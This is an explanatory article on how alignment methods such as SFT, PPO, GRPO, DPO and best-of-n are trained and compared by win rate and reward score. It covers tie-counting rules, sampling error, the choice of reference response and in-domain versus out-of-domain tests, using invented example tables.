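# Win Rates and Reward Scores for Comparing Aligned Language Models, In and Out of Domain

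## How alignment methods are trained and compared

After pretraining alone, a language model simply continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Developers use alignment methods to turn such a model into one whose answers people prefer.

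Researchers mostly compare the alignment methods in common use by win rate and reward score. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge (a person or another language model) prefers the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. A reward score is the number that a separate model, trained to predict human preferences, gives to an answer, usually averaged over a set of test questions. Researchers use these measures because many tasks, such as writing a summary, have no answer key that a program could use to check the result.

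Win rates and reward scores both depend on which test questions the researchers choose. A method that ranks first on questions like those used in training may not rank first on other kinds of questions, and the two measures may rank different methods first.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a response is the text it generates. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), the prompts were posts from the discussion site Reddit, and the responses were summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reddit users often add such a summary to their own posts under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and these summaries gave the researchers a human-written reference for each prompt.

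In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is cycling to the beach the next day for his first ever date. His own summary mentions the beach and that he is terrified. One model's summary leaves out his nerves but mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. Another model's summary mentions the bicycle and his nerves but not the girl. All three are passable, and it isn't obvious which is best.

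The same model can produce many different summaries of that post because it picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Researchers therefore call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy, written π, is a probability distribution over responses, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. It equals the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Training a policy means changing those probabilities.

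### Preference data

Most alignment methods learn from preference data. Each record contains a prompt, usually written x, and two responses, labeled as chosen (y_c) and rejected (y_r). Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries came from several sources, including the policy in training, earlier models and Reddit users, and people the researchers hired and instructed labeled them. In many newer datasets, a strong language model supplies the label.

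Comparisons are popular because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one. They also carry less information than they seem to. As Lambert points out, the chosen response need not be correct, only better than the other, and both may be poor.

### The methods

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to imitate examples. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable, by minimising −log π(y | x) averaged over the examples. This is the same next-token training as in pretraining, on better-chosen text. According to Stiennon and colleagues, its weakness is that the loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from harmless ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. Comparisons include SFT as a method in its own right, and the other methods usually start from an SFT model.

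**Reward modelling** turns preference data into a scoring function. It isn't an alignment method by itself, but PPO, GRPO and best-of-n all need its product. The developer takes a language model, often the SFT model, and adds a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response together. To connect that number with the labels, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score and that only the difference between two scores matters:

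$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x. On the right, r(x, y) is the score of response y to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.73 if y₁ scores 1 point higher, and 0.95 if it scores 3 points higher.

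Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here θ is the reward model's adjustable parameters, r_θ is the score it computes, D is the preference dataset, 𝔼 is the average over records in that dataset, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss on a record is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen summary 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen summary 1 point below. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen summary's score relative to the rejected one's.

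The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its predictions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that even adding a different amount for each prompt would leave the predicted preferences the same. The data therefore do not determine where zero lies. Stiennon and colleagues set it by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

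**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty** uses the reward model as a target. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process can drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

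R is the reward that the algorithm maximises, π is the policy in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which it started (usually the SFT model), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. With β = 0.05, a response loses 1 point of reward if it has become e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as probable as it was at the start. A 40-token response reaches that ratio if each token becomes about 1.65 times as probable. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

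Most of the early work used **proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** for this step. After the policy has answered a batch of prompts, another network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in each response. A token's advantage is the reward that followed it minus this estimate. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To limit the change, PPO tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the response was sampled. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 20 per cent more probable. The policy then generates new responses and the cycle repeats.

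**Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, removes the value model. That saves a good deal of memory, because the value model is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original work) and compares each with its siblings. The advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

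where r_i is its reward, G is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. If four summaries of one post score 1, 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Every token of a response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the ratio, but it puts the KL penalty into the loss as a separate term where PPO usually subtracts it from the reward.

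**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised reward is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turning that equation around expresses the reward through the policy:

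$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible response, which is hopelessly expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the starting model and the preference data:

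$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO training widens the gap between the chosen response's gain in probability and the rejected response's gain. The gap can widen even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. Lambert describes this as a core issue with DPO, since the lost probability must shift to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

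In **best-of-n**, the SFT model writes n responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The method does not train a policy. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) use n = 16 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Generating sixteen responses takes about sixteen times as much computation as generating one, so they include the method mainly as a control. It uses the same reward model as PPO but no reinforcement learning, which helps to show whether a difference between PPO and SFT comes from the reward model or from the way PPO optimises against it.

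Lambert describes leading commercial models as the product of many rounds of training with several methods, so none of them can be cleanly labeled "a DPO model" or "a PPO model." Research comparisons are simpler by design. They typically start every method from the same pretrained model, give each the same source of preferences, and compare the resulting models.

### In-domain, out-of-domain and the results table

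An in-domain test uses held-out prompts from the same source as the training data. For example, a developer who has trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts can test them on Reddit posts kept out of training. Stiennon and colleagues set aside about 5 per cent of their 123,169 posts as a validation set.

A harder test gives the same policies news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, as Kirk and colleagues do, and as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) do in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. The task is still called summarization, and even the instruction can stay the same. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes prompt formats that put "TL;DR:" after both Reddit posts and news articles. But a post about a first date is chatty, written in the first person, and ends by asking for advice,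 while a news article is formal and reports what happened to other people. The test is therefore out-of-domain, though only relative to the alignment data, since the web text used for pretraining includes plenty of news. The reference may also change, from a Reddit author's own summary to a set of news highlights, so "out-of-domain" can cover several kinds of shift at once.

Karouzos and colleagues also use more closely related domains, training on answers from a Reddit forum about engineering and testing on answers from one about cooking. They compare SFT, PPO, GRPO, DPO and two relatives of DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no frozen reference model.

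These results usually appear in a table with methods in rows and test sets in columns. The numbers in the table below are invented, and the methods are labeled with letters so that nobody mistakes the numbers for findings. All three policies were trained on Reddit posts. The reward scores are scaled so that the Reddit reference summaries average 0.

| Method | Win rate, Reddit (in-domain) | Reward score, Reddit (in-domain) | Win rate, news (out-of-domain) | Reward score, news (out-of-domain) |
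|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 0.9 | 47% | 0.8 |
| B | **66%** | 1.4 | 44% | **1.1** |
| C | 63% | **1.9** | **51%** | 0.4 |

The methods rank in a different order in each column. A developer who chose by the first column would pick B, which has the lowest win rate on news. C has the highest win rate on news but the lowest reward score there. Many papers also report a generalisation gap, which is the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score. A has the smallest gap in win rate (11 points, against 22 for B and 12 for C), although it doesn't lead in any column. The following sections explain how all four columns can be accurate measurements of the same three policies.

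## What a win rate measures

In the invented table above, method B has a win rate of 66 per cent on Reddit posts. Four things produce that number: the posts, the policy, the summaries it competes against, and the judge. The definition has a symbol for each of them:

$$\mathrm{WR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

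Here ρ is the distribution of prompts x, π is the policy, μ is the source of the reference responses y₀, and P(y ≻ y₀ | x) is the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response y to y₀. If every prompt has one fixed reference, such as the Reddit author's own summary, μ gives that reference probability 1 and the average over y₀ is no longer needed.

Suppose that, for the post about the first date, three out of four of the policy's summaries mention the bicycle and the nerves, and the judge prefers such a summary to the author's own with probability 0.6. The other summaries mention the girl instead, and the judge prefers them with probability 0.4. The policy's win rate on this post is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, and its overall win rate is the average over all posts.

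*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) calls the same quantity the total preference for one policy over another. It defines P as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to the alternative. The same value of 0.6, and so the same win rate, can therefore mean that everyone is close to indifferent, or that 60 per cent of people firmly prefer y and 40 per cent firmly prefer the alternative.

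### Estimating it

Researchers can't average over every possible post and summary, so they take a sample. *AlpacaEval*, a widely used automatic test of instruction following, has a fixed list of 805 instructions. The model under test writes one response to each, and the software pairs it with a stored response from a reference model. A judge, a version of GPT-4, reads the instruction and both responses. In the first version of the test, the judge picked one response, so each verdict was a 1 or a 0. The second version records the judge's probability of preferring the tested model. The win rate is the average verdict over the 805 instructions.

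Judges may favour whichever response they read first (or second). *AlpacaEval* randomises the order so that this bias cancels on average. A more careful method, at twice the cost, is to show each pair in both orders and average the two verdicts.

A win rate also depends on how ties are counted, and papers differ on this. *AlpacaEval* gives each side half a win if the two responses are identical. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It prefers the policy both times on 45 pairs and the reference both times on 25, calls 10 pairs a tie, and reverses its choice on the other 20 when the order changes. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) discards the reversals but keeps ties in the denominator. *LRHP* (2024) removes ties from the denominator, and the last row below assumes that reversals count as ties.

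| Counting rule | Calculation | Policy's win rate | Reference's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties and reversals count as half a win | (45 + 15) / 100 | 60% | 40% |
| Reversals discarded, ties kept in the denominator | 45 / 80 | 56% | 31% |
| Ties and reversals both removed | 45 / 70 | 64% | 36% |

The same verdicts give three win rates, and the highest is 8 points above the lowest. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) want any win rate to become 100 per cent minus its old value when the two sides swap places, which means a model scores exactly 50 per cent against itself. The middle rule also breaks this property. Under it, the two sides' win rates add up to 87 or 88 per cent, so 50 per cent no longer means "as good as the reference."

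### The argument that only a win rate will do

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that, of the many ways to score a policy, only a form of win rate makes sense if preference data are all one has. They start from how such data are produced. Someone picks a distribution of prompts and two sources of responses, and a judge labels which response is preferred. An evaluation, written φ, takes the policy, the prompts, the reference source and the judge, and returns a number. They impose two conditions on φ.

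The first, preference-consistency, concerns the simplest possible test, with one prompt x, a policy that always gives response y, and a reference that is always y₀. In that case the evaluation must rise whenever the judge's preference for y rises:

$$\phi = h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big), \qquad h \text{ strictly increasing}$$

The second, prevalence-consistency, requires each response to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If a policy behaves like π₁ a fraction a of the time and like π₂ otherwise, its score must be the matching average:

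$$\phi\big(a\pi_1 + (1-a)\pi_2\big) = a\,\phi(\pi_1) + (1-a)\,\phi(\pi_2)$$

The same equation must hold for mixtures of prompt distributions and for mixtures of reference sources, so φ is linear in each of the three.

The proof takes a few lines. Any policy over a finite set of responses is a mixture of policies that always give one response, and the same goes for prompts and references. Prevalence-consistency splits the evaluation into a weighted sum over single cases, each with one prompt, one response and one reference. Preference-consistency fixes the value of each case at h(P). Adding them up gives

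$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

which is the ordinary win rate if h leaves its input unchanged.

Average response length satisfies prevalence-consistency, but it ignores the judge, so a policy could rank first by always writing long answers that everyone rejects. Ranking accuracy is the share of recorded pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It can be perfect even when the policy usually writes bad responses. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, judges prefer A to B and strongly prefer both to C. A policy may rank A above B, matching the data, and still write C most of the time. If C never appears in the recorded pairs, ranking accuracy doesn't detect the problem. A score that isn't linear in the prompts no longer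 reflects the prompts the researcher chose, and one that isn't linear in the references no longer measures the policy against the chosen opponent.

Because a win rate is linear in the prompts, a policy's win rate on a mixture of Reddit posts and news articles is the average of its win rates on the two, weighted by their shares of the prompts. In the table in the previous section, method B scores 66 per cent on Reddit posts and 44 per cent on news articles, while method C scores 63 and 51. The ranking therefore depends on the mixture, and B leads only if more than 70 per cent of the prompts are Reddit posts.

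The theorem also leaves open the choice of h, and two scores in the family it allows can rank the same policies in opposite orders. Suppose policy P beats the reference with probability 0.7 on every prompt, while policy Q does so with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.35 on the rest. P has the higher ordinary win rate, 70 per cent against 67. But if h is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), P scores 0.85 and Q scores 1.99. Azar and colleagues object to the logit because it gives a small gain near certainty as much weight as a large gain near 50 per cent. A rise from 0.95 to 0.98 counts about as much as one from 0.50 to 0.73. The choice matters in practice because an average reward score amounts to a logit win rate when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

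### Are the premises right?

The proof is short because its premises already contain most of the conclusion. If a mixture is worth the average of its parts, then the evaluation is an average. Why a mixture should be valued this way remains an open question.

Linearity in the policy seems natural for a chatbot with many users, each of whom sends a prompt and reads one response. If 30 per cent of the responses come from a worse policy, then 30 per cent of the users get worse service, and averaging over responses gives them the correct weight.

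A developer may care about more than the average. Suppose one policy wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and never writes anything dangerous, while another wins 61 per cent but writes a dangerous response one time in a thousand. Those dangerous responses lower the ordinary win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, the same as if they were merely dull and the judge was sure to reject them. A developer who prefers the first policy is rejecting linearity, and can reasonably do so. *AlpacaEval*'s documentation lists the risks a model could cause among the things the test does not measure, and advises against using it to decide whether to release a model.

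The reliance on pairwise preferences is easier to defend if the claim is read narrowly. Zhang and Ranganath show what follows from preference data alone, not that such data are enough. A label doesn't record how strong the preference was or the reasons for it. If judges like a confident summary with an invented detail, every choice of h rewards the invention, and *AlpacaEval*'s documentation warns that crowd workers often favour style over factuality. A developer who can check the facts, or run the code a model has written, has information that the preference data lack, and the theorem gives no reason to ignore it.

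### Why win rate cannot reward variety

Linearity in the policy has a consequence that is easy to miss. For a single prompt, write q(y) for the average probability that response y beats the reference. The win rate on that prompt is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,q(y)$$

This is a weighted average, which cannot exceed its largest term, so a policy that always gives the response with the highest q is optimal. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves the same for one linear objective, in which each token's reward is a log-probability. The choice of h doesn't affect this result, because h only changes the values being averaged.

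Suppose someone asks for a name for a cat, and three suggestions beat the reference with probabilities 0.61, 0.60 and 0.10. A policy that always suggests the first has a win rate of 61 per cent, and one that alternates between the first two has a win rate of 60.5 per cent. Most people would probably prefer the second policy, or at least wouldn't call it worse, despite its lower win rate. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar example to argue that an ideal policy would give the two good responses about equally often. If those two responses were equally likely to beat the reference, every split between them would have the same win rate. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the same indifference in training on problems with checkable answers, where the objective depends only on the total probability of correct answers, however the policy divides it among them.

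Letting the user see several responses and counting the best does not fix this by itself. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that these best-of-n objectives still have a deterministic optimal policy. If one response has the highest score, drawing it n times already reaches the maximum. Variety helps only when it is uncertain what the user wants. Suppose half the users like only name A and half like only name B. With one suggestion per user, a policy that always suggests A and a policy that chooses between A and B by coin toss both please half the users. With two suggestions per user, the first policy still pleases half, but the second pleases three quarters, because a user misses out only if both tosses give the wrong name. An ordinary win rate hides this difference because it merges the two groups into one probability of 0.5.

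Variety can also help a policy when it faces an opponent that changes. If judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a rival can beat any policy that always chooses one of them, so an even mixture is the safe choice. Zhang and Ranganath discuss methods in which the opponent also trains. Against a fixed reference, the best policy needs no mixture, so a loss of variety, which Kirk and colleagues measured separately, can leave the win rate unchanged or even raise it. A policy with a high win rate can still vary its responses, since the KL penalty in training preserves some of the starting model's spread.

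### What happens when training aims at win rate

If win rate is the right measure, training for it directly ought to produce the best policies. PPO with a KL penalty comes close to training for win rate, because under the Bradley–Terry model its objective is a logit win rate minus the penalty. SFT on chosen responses and DPO minimise other losses.

A small example shows how much the training objective should matter. Suppose half of the starting model's summaries are of kind A and half of kind B, and the judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9. Against the starting model, A wins 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. SFT on the chosen summaries moves the policy to 70 per cent A, for a win rate of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, in general, the win rate of perfectly executed SFT over its starting model is 0.5 plus twice the variance of q among the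 starting model's responses, averaged over prompts. Here the variance is 0.04, which gives the same 58 per cent. PPO and DPO both aim for a policy that favours A more strongly. With β = 1 they should reach 90 per cent A and a win rate of 66 per cent, and with β = 0.1 they should give A almost always and win 70 per cent of the time.

Zhang and Ranganath tested such predictions on Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, using two public conversation datasets, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data. They trained a judge model on each dataset, then used it to relabel the training pairs and score the final policies. Because the judge's preferences were the ground truth in this setup, judge error could not explain a poor result.

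SFT did about as well as the theory predicts, and so did DPO with a strong KL penalty. PPO fell well short, as did DPO with a weak penalty. In theory, a weaker penalty (a smaller β) allows a higher win rate. On the Helpfulness and Harmlessness data, PPO's win rates were 70, 64, 69 and 55 per cent at β = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and on OpenAssistant the best result came at β = 0.1.

An imperfect reward model does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers replaced it with the judge itself, so that PPO trained on exactly the preferences that would later decide its score, win rates fell in all eight settings. On OpenAssistant, they fell from between 58 and 67 per cent to between 44 and 54 per cent.

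Zhang and Ranganath blame the optimisation. Across variants of direct win-rate training, runs that reached a better training loss tended to have a higher test win rate (p ≈ 0.00008), while the size of β and the source of the preferences showed no clear relation to test win rate. Part of the difficulty is noise. In most of these variants, PPO compared each sampled response with a single response from the starting model, so a decent response counted as a failure if the other happened to be unusually good. Removing the comparison response's score from the reward reduces that noise without changing the optimum. This raised the win rate from 52 to 70 per cent in one setting but lowered it from 73 to 67 per cent in another.

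The correlation with training loss suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. The experiments used one small model and one implementation of PPO, with a learning rate chosen from three candidates on one of the datasets. A better-tuned PPO might close much of the gap. The experiments do establish that a method's win rate reflects both what the method aims for and how well a particular training run went. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend repeating reinforcement learning with several random seeds, and choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate, since the model's loss can improve while its win rate falls.

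Their win rates also come from just 100 test prompts per dataset, which raises the question of how many prompts are enough.

### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If each verdict is a win or a loss, a win rate p from n independent prompts has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

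The standard error of a 50 per cent win rate is 5 points with 100 prompts and √(0.25/805) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 points, with *AlpacaEval*'s 805. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured win rate of 50 per cent on *AlpacaEval* is compatible with a true win rate from 46.5 to 53.5 per cent.

The difference between two policies' win rates is less certain than either win rate alone, because both are uncertain. Suppose each policy faces its own set of 500 prompts. This is a realistic size; *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) uses random sets of 500 user queries as a baseline. Each win rate then has a standard error of about 2.24 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of √(2.24² + 2.24²), or about 3.2 points. The win rates must differ by more than 6 points to be significant at the usual 95 per cent level.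 In the invented table, B's lead of 3 points over C on Reddit could easily be due to chance.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Questions about the same passage are not independent, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

Some of the noise comes from the policy, which might have written a better or worse response to the same prompt. Researchers can reduce this part by sampling several responses per prompt and averaging. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, four responses per prompt halve the variance, and no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. With 805 prompts, four responses each would lower the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.2, and further responses could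 not bring it below 1.0. The remaining error comes from the choice of prompts, and only more prompts will reduce it.

A cheaper improvement is to give both policies the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for everyone, perhaps because the reference response is excellent, and an unlucky draw of hard prompts then lowers both win rates together. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared bad luck:

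$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

A and B are the two policies' scores on one prompt, and dividing the result by n gives the squared standard error of the difference. Suppose both policies beat the reference on 200 of 500 shared prompts and both lose on another 200. Of the remaining 100, A alone wins 60 and B alone wins 40, so their win rates are 52 and 48 per cent. With the formula for separate prompt sets, the standard error of this 4-point gap is 3.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With the paired formula it is 2.0 points, and the gap just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 400 prompts on which the policies agree are no evidence of which is better, and pairing stops them from adding noise.

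Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how far apart two typical models must score on a programming test of 164 questions for the difference to be significant. They must differ by 11 points if they answer separate questions once each, by 8 if they answer the same questions, and by between 2 and 4 if their scores are also averaged over many answers. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain in precision for win rates may be larger or smaller. A results table that gives each method its own error bar doesn't show this gain, because two bars can overlap even when a paired test finds a clear difference.

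Pairing helps less with generalisation gaps. A single policy's in-domain and out-of-domain scores must come from different prompts, so with 500 prompts in each domain the gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points. But two policies can share prompts within each domain. If this reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores to 2 points in each domain, the difference between their gaps has a standard error of 2.8 points. In the invented table, method A's gap was 11 points and method C's was 12, a difference too small for a test of this size to detect.

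All of these formulas account for chance in the prompts and responses but treat the judge as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also counted the variation that comes from choosing one judge model or one wording of its instructions over another. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small. More prompts do not reduce this kind of error. Using the same judge for two policies cancels any general leniency, but if the judge favours one policy's style, another 10,000 prompts will make the win rate more precise without removing that bias.

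## How the reference response shapes the result

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a new variant of DPO against two kinds of opponent. Its 8-billion-parameter models beat the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data in about 79 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and 82 to 87 per cent on helpfulness prompts. On *AlpacaEval*, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, the same method won 21 per cent with one base model and 16 per cent with the other. GPT-4 Turbo's greater strength probably explains part of the gap, but the prompts and training data also differed.

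### Which question each reference answers

A win rate against human-written references measures how often the judge prefers the policy's responses to those of a particular group of people. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A win rate of 60 per cent against these summaries means that the judge prefers the policy to a casual writer more often than not, but it doesn't show how the policy would compare with an editor.

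The chosen response in a preference dataset is a convenient reference because it already exists. The win rate then measures how often the policy beats the better of two recorded answers. Both answers may be poor, so a win rate of 80 per cent can come from a good policy or from weak references.

If the reference is the model from which training started, the win rate shows whether alignment training helped. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses *AlpacaEval*'s instructions but compares each model with its own unaligned version. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on human labels won only 43.9 per cent of comparisons with its SFT version on one dataset, so by the judge's preferences it had become worse. However, these win rates can't rank policies that started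 from different models, because a weak starting model is easier to beat.

Using a fixed strong model as the reference lets researchers compare their policy with published results without running the other policies again. *AlpacaEval* and Arena-Hard both work this way. The original Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Alignment papers from 2026, including *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and *S-SPPO*, commonly report both benchmarks.

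Papers share an opponent only if they use the same version of *AlpacaEval*. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) still runs the instructions against text-davinci-003, the much older OpenAI model from the first version. A win rate from that paper is weak evidence of how its policies would do against GPT-4 Turbo. Even with an unchanged reference, a result may not be repeatable. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation because OpenAI had retired the model that served as judge in earlier papers. When they rescored older models with a newer judge, the SFT model beat all eight alignment methods built on it, although SFT had the lowest win rate in their own *AlpacaEval* results.

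Paid professional work is the most demanding reference in current use. Comparing a model's work against it measures whether a client could accept the model's work in place of a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, discussed below, uses this reference.

The word "reference" also has two other meanings in this literature. The frozen starting model in the KL penalty is often called the reference model, even if the evaluation never compares anything with it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a reference is a good answer that the judge consults while comparing two other answers. Consulting it raised the average accuracy of 11 judge models from 73.7 to 79.1 per cent.

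### Compression near 0 and 100 per cent

Policies are hard to tell apart when the reference is much stronger or weaker than they are. The table uses the Bradley–Terry formula to show how the win rate of a policy with score s against a reference with score s₀ changes when the policy improves by one score unit.

| Policy's score minus reference's | Win rate | Win rate after gaining 1 unit | Rise in points |
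|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 |

The same improvement is worth 23 points in the middle of the scale and 3 points near either end. Sampling error also shrinks near the ends, which helps, but it shrinks more slowly. Near a win rate p, a small change in score moves the win rate by p(1 − p) times that change. Dividing the win rate's standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), by that factor gives the standard error in score units:

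$$\mathrm{SE}(s - s_0) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

With 805 prompts, the standard error of the log-odds of winning is 0.07 at a win rate of 50 per cent, 0.16 at 95 per cent and 0.23 at 2.5 per cent. Matching the precision at 50 per cent would take about 5 times as many prompts at 95 per cent and 10 times as many at 2.5 per cent.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how the choice of reference model affects real rankings. They had judge models compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard's second version. They then tested how well they could recover the resulting ranking from only the comparisons with a single reference model, or "anchor." With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using the mid-strength model Gemma 3 27B as the anchor gave a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking,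 while using the strongest model, o3, gave 0.818. (This correlation is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders.) The ranking with Gemma as anchor ordered 5 of the 231 pairs of models differently from the full ranking, and the ranking with o3 ordered 21 differently.

When o3 was the reference, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts did not help rank the others. Averaged over all pairs of models, the two models in a pair received different verdicts on only 45 per cent of prompts. With o3 Mini, the best reference by this measure, the figure was 61 per cent.

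The choice of reference affects how many prompts a test needs to detect the small differences that alignment papers report. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one policy does better than another on 55 per cent of the prompts that separate them, a test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Because many prompts don't separate the two policies, the whole test needs between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts, depending on the reference, which is more than the 750 in Arena-Hard. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the new method leads DPO on *AlpacaEval* by 25.15 per cent to 24.60, a difference of about four wins in 805.

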